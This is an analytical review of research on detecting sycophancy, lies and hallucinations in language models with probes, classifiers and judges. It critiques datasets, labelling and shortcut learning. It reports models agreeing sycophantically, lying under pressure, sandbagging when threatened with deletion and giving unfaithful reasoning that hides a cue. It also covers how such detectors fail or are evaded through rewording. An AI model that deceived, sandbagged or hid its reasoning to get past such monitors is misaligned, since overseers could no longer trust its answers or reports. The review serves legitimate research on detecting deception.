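Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether a model's activations distinguish sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They used nine sets of simple questions, one on arithmetic and eight on facts such as which country a city is in. They varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the reply praised the user. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that it could not be repeating a false claim out of ignorance.

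They also phrased the praise in many different ways and added decoys such as "perfectly adequate", which has the form of praise but is neutral. However, they counted any effusive praise of the user as sycophantic, so their results don't show whether a model distinguishes warranted from unwarranted praise.

For each behaviour, they averaged the activations *h* over the examples that show it and subtracted the average over the examples that don't:

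w = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent).

Each direction *w* works as a simple probe that scores a new example as *h·w*. On arithmetic questions with Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of agreement apart was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, where the model mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. The AUROC rose above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. Praise was already easy to separate by layer 8.

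The directions follow the same pattern. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, it was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer. So a probe on an early layer could be little more than an agreement detector, while a probe trained on the same examples at a deeper layer could detect something more specific.

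A probe can detect a difference that the model does not use. To test for this, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models by adding multiples of *w* to their activations during text generation. Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the changes in genuine agreement and praise averaged only 1.0 point. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards praise was less selective. The praise rate changed by 38.8 points, and the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 7.9 points.

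The effects were also less selective on questions that people often get wrong, such as what lies under Denver Airport. On these questions, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. The ratio was 2.9 for the genuine agreement direction.

This is good evidence that a model's activations contain more than a general signal for agreement, but it is less clear that the extra information concerns deference to the user. In this data, sycophantic and genuine agreement both repeat the user's answer, and they differ in whether that answer is true. A probe could therefore separate them by detecting false replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty is still an open question. One way to investigate it would be to test the probe on false answers that contradict the user, which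 are not sycophantic.

### When the reply is identical

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset in which the wording of the reply does not show whether it is sycophantic. They took facts from a large knowledge base and made a true and a false version of each. A user states one version, and the assistant agrees. For example, a user who claims to have taught history for over 15 years says that Wilhelmina Beatrice Rahner is married to Harry Houdini, which is true, or to Edward Fortunatus, which is false. The assistant replies "You're right." to both, but only agreement with the false claim counts as sycophantic.

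The dataset has 71,708 such facts. Each appears in ten formats, including a hedged guess, a confident assertion, a claim of authority and an emotional appeal. Each format has a pair of examples per fact, for a total of 1,434,160 examples. The reply is fixed for each format, so both examples in a pair have the same reply.

No classifier that reads only the reply can beat chance here, however capable it is or however much data it is trained on. It must give both replies in a pair the same score, so its scores have the same distribution in both classes and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, with ties counted as half.

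A detector that also reads the user's message can do better, but it has to distinguish true claims from false ones. One of the probes Wu and Wei tested on these pairs reads every layer at every token, so it had access to both the claim and the model's processing of it. They kept whole types of fact out of the training set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising, say, who is married to whom. The table shows how many labelled examples this probe needed on four sizes of Qwen2.5.

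| Model size (parameters) | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5,200 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 3 billion | 810 | 2,800 | Not reached |
| 14 billion | 710 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 72 billion | 280 | 780 | 2,200 |

With a million labels, the error (one minus AUROC) roughly follows 0.115·N^(−0.41), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives an AUROC of about 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.98 for the largest. The improvement with size makes sense if the probe relies on facts stored in the model, since larger models store more of them.

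One of the ten formats requires more than spotting a false answer. The user says "I don't think the answer is" followed by a name, and the assistant replies "You're right, it isn't." This agreement is sycophantic when the name is the *correct* answer. A probe that detected perfectly whether the named answer was correct but ignored the "don't" would be right on nine formats and wrong on every example in the tenth. If the formats are equally common, its AUROC would be 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90. The probes on the larger models scored higher, so they must have responded to more than the truth of the named answer.

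Some clues in the wording remain. When the fact is a person's given name, the correct answer often resembles part of the full name in the question. A classifier could use this resemblance to reach an AUROC of 0.85 on given names in the true and false statements from which the pairs derive. A word-count baseline scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 public AI safety datasets that Wu and Wei examined. They left out a well-known set of sycophancy questions because it uses a single template and its labels leak between the training and test data.

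The pairs also don't test whether a probe detects agreement, because the assistant agrees in every example. A probe trained only on these pairs could get a perfect score by detecting that the user has said something false, and it might then flag a reply that politely corrects the user. A word list, by contrast, can detect agreement but not whether the claim is true. A good test set would need replies that agree and replies that disagree with both true and false claims.

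It is also unclear whether the models knew the facts. Wu and Wei kept a fact only if their smallest model accepted the true version and rejected the false one, and they assumed that larger models would know it too. If the smallest model judged all 575,922 pairs of true and false statements in their full collection, only about 12% passed, whereas random guessing would pass 25%. The model probably gave the same answer to both versions most of the time, and some of the facts that passed may be lucky guesses. Agreement with the false version of such a fact could come from ignorance rather than sycophancy.

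### A direction that captured agreement in general

The contrast in the training data matters as much as the information in the activations. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Researchers often use such directions to make models less sycophantic and typically check whether the model then agrees less with users' opinions, but Buchan also checked whether it agreed less with facts.

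The test uses 25 topics with two opposing statements each, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". In separate conversations, the user states each one as an opinion and asks for a yes or no. A topic counts as sycophantic if the model agrees with both statements more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this standard, most of them matters of taste.

The model's response to the second statement often changes how we interpret its response to the first. For example, the model apparently has a stable preference for books over movies, because it agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. The 90% agreement alone would have looked sycophantic.

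Adding the direction made the model disagree more, including with statements that are plainly true. On six topics with a clear scientific answer, agreement with the correct statement fell by 20%. For example, the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. Tests that include only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rarely agreed with those.

However, the direction reduced agreement much more on the sycophantic topics than on correct statements. Agreement started at 93% on the sycophantic topics and fell by 89%, while on correct statements it started at 96% and fell by 14%. The size of the drop correlated with how often the model agreed with both sides of a topic, at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Buchan notes that agreement with both sides may measure how shallow the model's agreement is, since a weakly held answer is easy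 to push in either direction.

The direction would make a poor detector. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of the activation space but projected equally onto the direction, so its score would not distinguish them. Steering was selective in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, but Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled sycophantic agreement separately from genuine agreement, whereas Buchan pooled all agreement. Layer depth may also have contributed to the different results, since Buchan worked mainly at layer 8 of 32, although the effect on true statements also appeared at layer 16. A developer who wants a sycophancy detector should therefore include plenty of justified agreement among the non-sycophantic examples.

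### Examples with increasing sycophancy

Another approach is to grade sycophancy by degree instead of using a yes-or-no label. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a neutral reply, then rewrites it three times, making it more sycophantic each time. It does the same in the opposite direction, which gives seven levels from −3 to +3. A judge's sycophancy scores followed the intended levels closely, with a rank correlation of 0.887.

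Bohacek and colleagues then decomposed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into 65,536 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network meant to express activations as combinations of a few interpretable concepts. They kept the features whose average activation never fell from one level to the next as the replies moved away from neutral. They trained linear classifiers on these features to tell levels −3, 0 and +3 apart, and the classifiers matched or beat the comparison judges.

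They argue that a feature that rises steadily with the behaviour is more likely to be a cause than an accidental correlate. Requiring a steady rise would exclude a feature for a phrase that appears at only one level. It would not exclude a feature for praise if the model adds a little more praise with every rewrite, because that feature would also rise steadily. Some of the selected features do seem to reflect style. One was automatically described as "formal honorific salutations across multiple languages", and another concerns superlatives that establish someone's expertise in role-play.

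Bohacek and colleagues checked stylistic properties including politeness, hedging, sentiment and length, and found only modest changes across levels, which makes a simple shortcut through tone or length less likely. But the check does not separate flattery from agreement with false beliefs, and the judge's single score could rise with either. The "neutral" replies were also not especially neutral, with a median sycophancy score of 8. Rating each level separately for praise and for endorsement of the user's belief would show which one the features track.

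### When praise is the behaviour

A detector can be right to respond to praise, because excessive praise is a form of sycophancy. If a reply's only fault is flattery, deleting "you're brilliant" removes the fault, so by Eisenstein's criterion the wording is legitimate evidence. It isn't enough evidence by itself, because praise can also be deserved.

*Sycophantic Praise* proposes a measure that combines the two. A language model first finds each sentence of praise and rates its intensity. It also notes whether the praise is for the person, their process or their result. The total for each type is the observed praise, *P*. The measure then estimates how much praise the situation warrants:

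W = α·σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)).

*V* is the quality of the user's contribution and *E* is the quality expected from that user, both between 0 and 1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other constants come from human judgements. The excess is *P* − *W*, or zero if the praise is no more than the situation warrants. The final score is a weighted sum over the three types.

Suppose a reply to a correct answer (*V* = 1) has a praise level of 0.8, and take the invented constants α = 1, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 3. If the answer came from a child with an expected score of 0.2, the warranted praise level is about 0.92, so the reply's praise is not excessive. If it came from an engineer with an expected score of 0.95, the warranted level is about 0.54, so the same words exceed it by about 0.26.

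On held-out human labels, the measure reached an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a judge and 0.763 for an earlier set of measures of social sycophancy. Part of this advantage probably arises because two of the authors labelled the data and the measure's constants were fitted to their labels. Two experienced schoolteachers who had seen only a definition of praise agreed moderately with those labels (an average Cohen's κ of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better with each other (0.581). So people recognise excessive praise but differ on how much is excessive.

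The results also suggest that a praise detector would be most useful on moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, but in 1.3% of replies about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies about moral reasoning. A developer who tested only on questions with clear right answers would find almost no excessive praise, and so would learn very little about whether the detector works.

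### What judges miss

Judges also identify flattery more easily than other kinds of sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a Gemma-2 model 948 situations that put social pressure on it to agree. A system prompt assigned it a persona that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, or a neutral persona as a baseline.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, correctly identified the type of reply from its text 57.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 72.0% for approval-seeking replies, which tend to be openly flattering, and 48.6% for warm ones. It was 18.7% for conflict-avoiding replies, which are typically hedged and cautious, about the rate expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that a judge has fewer cues when a model gives in quietly. The judge may still have noticed that the conflict-avoiding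 replies were sycophantic, since it often confused them with the warm ones.

Linear probes identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onward. The comparison with the judges is unfair, because the probes used activations from a model given the persona's instructions, while the judges had only the reply. The probes may have detected only which instructions were present, a problem that also affects lie-detection datasets built from instructed lies.

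Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations designed to produce each kind of agreement. New probes were 96.7% accurate at layer 18, but the situations still differed in their text, so the probes could have detected the kind of pressure the user applied instead of the model's response to it. Transfer between the two set-ups is more informative, because only one uses persona instructions. Transfer was poor at first, but accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers subtracted a constant difference between the two sets of activations. Something common to both set-ups therefore distinguishes the three types of agreement, though it could still be a representation of the social situation the model has read about.

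## Can lies be recognised from their wording?

A reader can't see whether a writer believes a statement, so wording can reveal a lie only if lying changes how people or models write. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why it might, and many text-based lie detectors build on their ideas.

### Cues in people's lies

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) summarises theories about how the wording of lies differs from that of true statements. Inventing a story takes more effort than remembering one, so lies should have shorter, simpler sentences. Liars may distance themselves from what they say by using "I" less and "they" more. Accounts of invented events should lack the sights, sounds, places and times of a real memory, and lies should express more negative emotion. The predictions about certainty conflict, because the usual list of cues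 includes both hedges such as "maybe" and emphatic words such as "definitely".

The measured differences in wording between lies and true statements are small. *Domain-Independent Deception* (Verma, Dershowitz et al., 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 79 cues from 44 studies, which found that liars used fewer sensory words, distanced themselves more and expressed more negative emotion than people telling the truth, but did not express more uncertainty.

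Some cues are associated with lies in one setting and with truths in another. *Lying Through One's Teeth* (Yeh and Ku, 2021) compared how often each category of word occurs in lies and in truths across seven datasets. Words such as "we" and "friend" were more common in lies during Diplomacy, an online board game, but more common in truths in courtroom testimony. Diplomacy players tend to deceive their allies, so their lies often mention the alliance. A detector that learned from the game to treat these words as signs of lying would be misled by them in court.

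Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that much of earlier detectors' success came from how researchers had collected the data. They therefore had each participant write a truthful and a deceptive text on the same subject. Participants read ten statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump", and chose the one they believed most strongly. They confirmed the belief and gave reasons for it, which made them less likely to talk themselves out of it later. Then they wrote one persuasive argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. This produced 804 texts in English and 968 in German. For an earlier German set of 1,031 texts, the researchers had asked participants about their beliefs only after they had written the texts.

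None of the cues correlated significantly with deception in any of the three sets. Some did in four older English datasets, but only weakly, and the useful cues differed between datasets. For example, a standard score for "authentic" language indicated truth in two sets of opinions and deception in a set of personal plans. A fine-tuned language model reached a macro-F₁ of nearly 0.8 on one of the opinion sets, but every kind of detector was close to chance on the new texts. Prompted models mostly labelled the new texts truthful. Their explanations often referred to factual correctness, although the prompt stated that intention mattered more.

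This is good evidence against a strong general trace of lying, but it doesn't rule out weak ones. With 804 texts and a correction for about a hundred cues, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.12 to count as significant. Lying was also easy in this task, because everyone was writing to persuade, about matters like camels' humps, with little at stake. Nobody had to invent a memory, as they would for a false alibi, and that kind of lie might well leave more traces.

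### Detectors that learn the source

Reported accuracies for fake-news detectors often exceed 98%, even though checking whether an article is true usually requires evidence from outside it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news. Its 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The label therefore records who published an article, which is only loosely related to whether the article is true.

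A classifier that saw only the topic label made no errors, because the real and fake articles have different topic labels. A classifier that saw only the text had an F₁ of 0.994. Removing Reuters' name and the duplicate articles lowered this only to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F₁ of 0.926. Those words included "said" and the days of the week, which indicated real articles, and "video" and "image", which indicated fake ones. They reflect each publisher's house style, which runs through the whole text, so no list of banned words would remove it.

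Verma then tested three classifiers on LIAR, a set of short political statements that the website PolitiFact has fact-checked. AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement "real". The LIAR statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for ISOT articles, so the change in length may explain some of the drop. A test on unfamiliar topics within ISOT avoids that problem. A small pretrained language model had done better than a simple linear classifier on ordinary test data, but on the unfamiliar topics its F₁ was 0.69 and the linear classifier's was 0.94, after an adjustment for class balance. The more powerful model had apparently fitted the shortcut more closely.

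Rewording can also expose such a detector. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and a language model rewrite personal stories to mislead a classifier. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.59 on the people's versions and to 0.77 on the model's. The model made 90.6% of the deceptive stories look truthful to the classifier, but only 4.2% of the truthful ones look deceptive. Even a request to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, made 35.4% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful.

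The true drop was larger than the difference between these AUROCs. The 0.86 was measured on the whole test set, but the rewriters worked only on stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, so its AUROC on those stories was 1 before rewriting. It is also unclear whether the classifier ever detected lying, because the "deceptive" stories were imagined ones from a dataset intended for comparing imagination with memory.

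Pfründer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which 3,653 deception classifiers averaged 74.4% accuracy, much higher than people's accuracy. But this average doesn't show how accurate the classifiers would be on a different dataset.

### Cues that several kinds of deception share

Verma and colleagues (a different Verma from the one who audited ISOT) are more optimistic, arguing that earlier reviews dismissed general cues too quickly, partly because each study under review covered only one narrow kind of deception. They analysed fake news, job scams, phishing emails, product reviews and political statements. After removing metadata and mentions of news sources, they selected the features that contributed most to detection in each. Seventeen features appeared in all five selections, mostly basic parts of speech and very common words such as "and" and "the". However, this overlap alone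 is weak evidence of a shared cue, because a feature can help on two datasets while indicating deception in one and honesty in the other, as "we" does in Diplomacy and in court.

Transfer between kinds of deception is a better test. Verma and colleagues trained language models on each of five kinds and tested them on the other four. The models did better than chance in 10 of the 20 combinations and worse than chance in eight. Models trained on fake news did better than chance on all four other kinds.

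Unfortunately, they made the comparison with F₁, on which a coin flip is easy to beat. If a share *q* of the texts is deceptive,

F₁ of a coin flip = 2q / (1 + 2q), and F₁ of flagging everything = 2q / (1 + q).

Flagging every text as deceptive always gives a higher F1 score than flagging texts by coin flip. For the political statements, of which 44% count as deceptive, flagging everything scores 0.61 and the coin flip 0.47. A model could therefore beat the coin flip by calling nearly everything deceptive, or rank the texts well and still lose to it by flagging very few. AUROC would have distinguished these cases because it measures only how well a model ranks the texts.

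They also trained 100 models on all five kinds of deception at once. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, which Verma and colleagues consider strong support for universal signals of deception. But the models also differed in learning rate and other settings, so some may have done better on every kind because they were better trained. Weak cues probably carry over between some kinds of deception, since phishing emails and job scams, for example, are likely to have something in common. These results don't show that the cues are strong enough to identify individual lies.

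### Training a detector on models' own lies

Researchers can check a language model's beliefs by asking the same question in a neutral conversation, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used this method to collect about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Earlier detectors had transferred poorly between kinds of lie, for instance on the Liars' Bench benchmark. One suspected cause was training on lies that the model had not produced itself, so Hopkins and colleagues collected mainly on-policy lies, meaning lies that the model had produced itself.

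They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure. If the new answer contradicted the recorded belief, they treated it as a candidate lie and asked a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model would stick to it. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other background information. The main kinds of lie were as follows.

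| Kind of lie | How the researchers elicited it |
|---|---|
| Factual | The model represents someone with a reason to deny a fact. |
| Sandbagging | For example, the prompt tells a chess-playing model that too high a rating will lead to its deletion. |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a wrong answer with a star and justifies the choice without mentioning the star. |
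| Sycophancy | The user expresses a wrong opinion. |
| Role-play | The model plays a character who would mislead people, such as a company spokesperson during a product recall. |

GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels. The largest changes were in sycophancy, where any switch to the user's opinion had originally been labelled a sycophantic lie. This included switches that happened by chance because a model answered somewhat randomly.

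Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect their own lies. Each training example was a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model learned to answer A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the kinds of lie and held out the other half for testing, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

With training, the detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training longer or on a wider mix of lies did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, which suggests that the detectors had learned something simple.

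Surface similarity between settings was a better predictor of transfer than the researchers' own categories of lie. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could handle ASCII (plain-text characters) also worked on chess sandbagging, where the model again appears less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging.

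### Why larger models did well without training

Larger models often beat the fine-tuned detectors with only a prompt. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. The transcripts therefore seem to contain enough information for a capable model to recognise most of the lies, but the fine-tuned detectors did not learn to use it.

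However, Qwen's scores may overstate how well it detects lies. In the debate setting, the system prompt tells the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for any detector that can read the prompt. GPT-5 also produced the labels, and some of the detection prompts include definitions of lying like the ones it used, so a high score partly measures how well Qwen and GPT-5 agree.

Results are very different for lies told by people. Velutharambath and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than smaller models at detecting deceptive arguments. These models are older, but the tasks also differ in a more basic way. A model can compare a claim about password cracking or a criminal conviction with facts it learned in training, but it can't check what a stranger believes about camels that way. Good results on factual lies may therefore come mostly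 from fact-checking, which would not work on lies the detector can't verify, such as those about a model's own reasons for an answer.

### Did the models really lie?

All of these scores depend on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that such examples are hard to collect. Without them, nobody can establish how reliable a detector is. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, where a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal, and a transcript rarely shows whether a false statement was part of such a strategy.

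Hopkins and colleagues derive several specific problems from this argument. Many misleading answers may be reflexes triggered by a cue in the prompt. In role-play, it is unclear whether a false statement belongs to the model or to its character. A prompt can also change what the model believes.

Checking a model's beliefs beforehand helps, but it doesn't settle whether a later false statement is a lie. Suppose a model says in a neutral conversation that a company recalled a medicine because of contamination, and then, as the company's spokesperson, blames the packaging. The model may be lying, it may be reciting a character's lines, or the persona may have changed which answer it represents as true. If it repeats the claim when asked "Are you sure?", the claim is less likely to be a random slip, but the model could repeat it in all three cases.

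How much this matters depends on the detector's purpose. A reflexive lie still counts as a lie because the definition doesn't require a plan. But a developer who wants to know whether a model is scheming also needs evidence of a plan, which labels based on contradictions don't provide. Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own.

Wrong labels can also lower a detector's score directly, but random errors can't explain the gap between the trained and held-out kinds of lie unless the held-out kinds had much worse labels. If a random share *e* of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 1 − *e*. Scores of 0.70 to 0.75 could therefore come from labels that are 25% to 30% wrong, but the same error rate would have limited the scores on the trained kinds too, and those reached 0.95.

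Systematic errors by GPT-5 could explain the detectors' high scores, because a detector can learn such errors. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on about four fifths of 65 transcripts. If all the disagreements were random mistakes by GPT-5, no detector could have scored much above 0.82. The detectors did, so either the annotator was often wrong when the two disagreed, or the detectors learned GPT-5's systematic errors. A sample of 65 is too small to show which explanation is right.

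### Explanations for the failed transfer

Hopkins and colleagues consider three explanations besides a simple shortcut. One is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers, such as a star's influence on its choice, when it explains them. Training it to report that influence would then be futile. In support, they note that models were better at judging whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than whether they had lied themselves. However, the basic third-person prompt also asked for a written analysis and a score out of 100, while the basic self-report prompt asked for a single letter, so part of the advantage may come from the extra reasoning.

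Lack of access explains unfaithful reasoning better than it explains factual lies, because a model that lies about a fact still gives the right answer whenever someone asks neutrally. It also doesn't explain well why a detector fails to use evidence in the transcript, since a detector can notice a star beside the wrong answer without any insight into itself.

Some of the labelled lies may also be reflexes. Hopkins and colleagues compare them to a stick insect, which gives observers a false belief without planning to. Labels for "self-sycophancy", where a model favours statements it takes to be its own, were especially unstable, and 46% of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. A detector trained on such examples may learn only to recognise agreement, as some sycophancy detectors do.

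But label quality doesn't closely match how well detectors transferred. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie did worst on sandbagging, even though GPT-5 and the human annotator agreed on 9 of 10 sandbagging transcripts. Sycophancy had some of the most disputed labels, yet detectors transferred reasonably well between its variants.

The remaining explanation is that context changes what a model believes. If a model playing a spokesperson represents the company's story as true, its statement isn't a lie, and a detector trained on it learns to recognise a change of context. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that this would explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. That is plausible, but the factual lie they print also comes from a model playing a spokesperson. Both kinds of lie may therefore involve the same change in belief, which would then not explain why detectors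 failed to transfer between them.

A lexical shortcut requires none of these assumptions. Even with perfect labels and a model with complete self-knowledge, training would favour any wording that separated lies from truths in each setting. The examples that Hopkins and colleagues print contain plenty of such wording. In the chess example, the prompt for the lie threatens the model with deletion and the prompt for the truthful answer doesn't. In another pair, both transcripts include a question about cracking passwords, but only the one with the lie mentions breaking into a boss's email. The star appears only beside the lie. If the rest of the data is similar, a detector could do very well on these settings by reading the prompts and ignoring the answers, but those cues would not help it detect a new kind of lie.

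The explanations are compatible, because doubtful labels and missing self-knowledge both leave a detector with little to learn except wording. The shortcut explanation accounts for more of the results than any other, including the fast learning and the transfer between settings that look alike, but the evidence for it is indirect. Different kinds of lie might have little in common inside a model, in which case a detector that had learned the real signs of one kind would also fail on the rest.

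One test would be to train a word-count baseline with the same split between trained and new kinds of lie. If it also scored about 0.95 on the trained kinds and 0.70 on the new ones, wording alone would be enough to explain the results. Another would be to train the detector on pairs in which the same prompt leads to both a lie and a truthful answer, as in von Klinski and colleagues' second dataset. If the detector then transferred better, the prompts were probably the problem. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so other training methods might also do better.

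### Recognising roles when nobody is deceiving

Social games are another source of deceptive text. In Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, who pretend to be on the villagers' side when the players debate each day whom to eliminate. A researcher could easily treat everything the wolves say as deceptive and everything the other players say as honest.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games that 12 language models played in Chinese. A classifier that used only the frequencies of characters and short character strings could tell the wolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 51% for guessing.

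They then ran the same kind of classifier on two groups from the villagers' side: ordinary villagers and players with special roles, such as the seer, who secretly checks one player each night. Its accuracy was 89.8%. Neither group belongs to the deceiving side, so the classifier was probably recognising what each role talks about, for example a seer's reports on other players. A score of 88.1% for wolves is therefore no evidence that the classifier detects deception. (In both tests, statements from the same game could appear in the training and test data, which may have raised both scores.)

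Leaving out the special roles makes the comparison fairer. When Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, five language models acting as judges identified the speaker's side from a single statement 61% to 70% of the time. This still doesn't measure lie detection, because wolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal. Nobody checked which statements were false, and the speaker's side is not a substitute for that check because wolves can tell the truth and villagers can be wrong.

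The individual cues were no more reliable than they are for people. Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did. Nearly all of the difference in emotional language, which looked like the clearest sign of a wolf, came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words. The counts of emotional words also correlated only weakly (0.157) with how emotional human raters found the statements.

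A better dataset would label whether each statement contains a falsehood, regardless of its speaker's role. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this for another set of Werewolf games. It includes equal numbers of statements with and without falsehoods from each side, so identifying the wolves doesn't help a detector find falsehoods.

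## What do hallucination detectors respond to?

Hallucinations are easier to label than lies in one respect, because nobody has to establish what the model believes. But checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers use existing wrong answers, apply an automatic rule that compares each answer with a reference, or ask a judge. Each of these methods can make the label depend on the answer's wording.

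### When the prompt contains the answer

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. They report that the prompts in four of the datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer to the question. These datasets are HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. A detector can then find the hallucinations by comparing texts, even if nothing in the model's activations reflects whether it can answer correctly.

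To measure how far such a comparison can go, they built a baseline called TXTEMB:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)).

Here *r_hal* is the hallucinated answer and *r_ref* is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. The cosine is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. TXTEMB is the text comparison that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It doesn't use the model, but it also scored 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

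Six of the 22 methods also scored above 0.85 on HaluEval, including the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, at 0.96. DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when the researchers had the model write its own answers to the questions. This drop is the best evidence that DRIFT's high score came from the set-up. But the change also replaced ChatGPT's invented answers with the model's real mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

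Fifteen of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt. Leaked answers therefore explain the inflated scores of a few detectors, but most of the detectors didn't work on this benchmark.

The leak is avoidable because HaluEval stores the correct and hallucinated answers separately. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model only the question and a source passage, and keeps the hallucinated answer for evaluation.

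### Is TXTEMB a fair control?

The formula gives one number for a pair of answers, and swapping the answers doesn't change it. The number therefore can't show which answer is the hallucination, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how they get an AUROC from it.

TXTEMB needs the reference answer, which a detector usually lacks in ordinary use. Comparing answers with the reference exposes wrong ones even in a dataset where their wording doesn't give them away. If the reference is "Paris", the comparison will catch "Lyon", although nothing about the word "Lyon" suggests a hallucination.

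TXTEMB is therefore a fair control for a detector that has the correct answer in its prompt, because that detector could make the same comparison. It is a poor test of whether hallucinated answers have a recognisable style, so the 0.98 score is weak evidence that ChatGPT's hallucinated answers in HaluEval have one. Training a word-count baseline on the answers alone would be a better test.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute a detector's score to the artifact if it is within 0.05 of TXTEMB's score. But two methods can reach the same score in different ways, as with the naive Bayes baseline for harmful requests. They also apply the rule unevenly. They mark a variant of DRIFT that scored 0.95 on HaluEval as affected by the artifact, but list DRIFT itself, which scored 0.96, as the best artifact-free result.

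### Answers without the leak

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, have no answers in the prompt, according to the paper. HaluBench covers questions from several fields, and an automated judge supplied its labels. RAGTruth consists of answers based on retrieved documents, and human experts labelled the answers. The table gives the AUROC of several methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
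|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TXTEMB | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |

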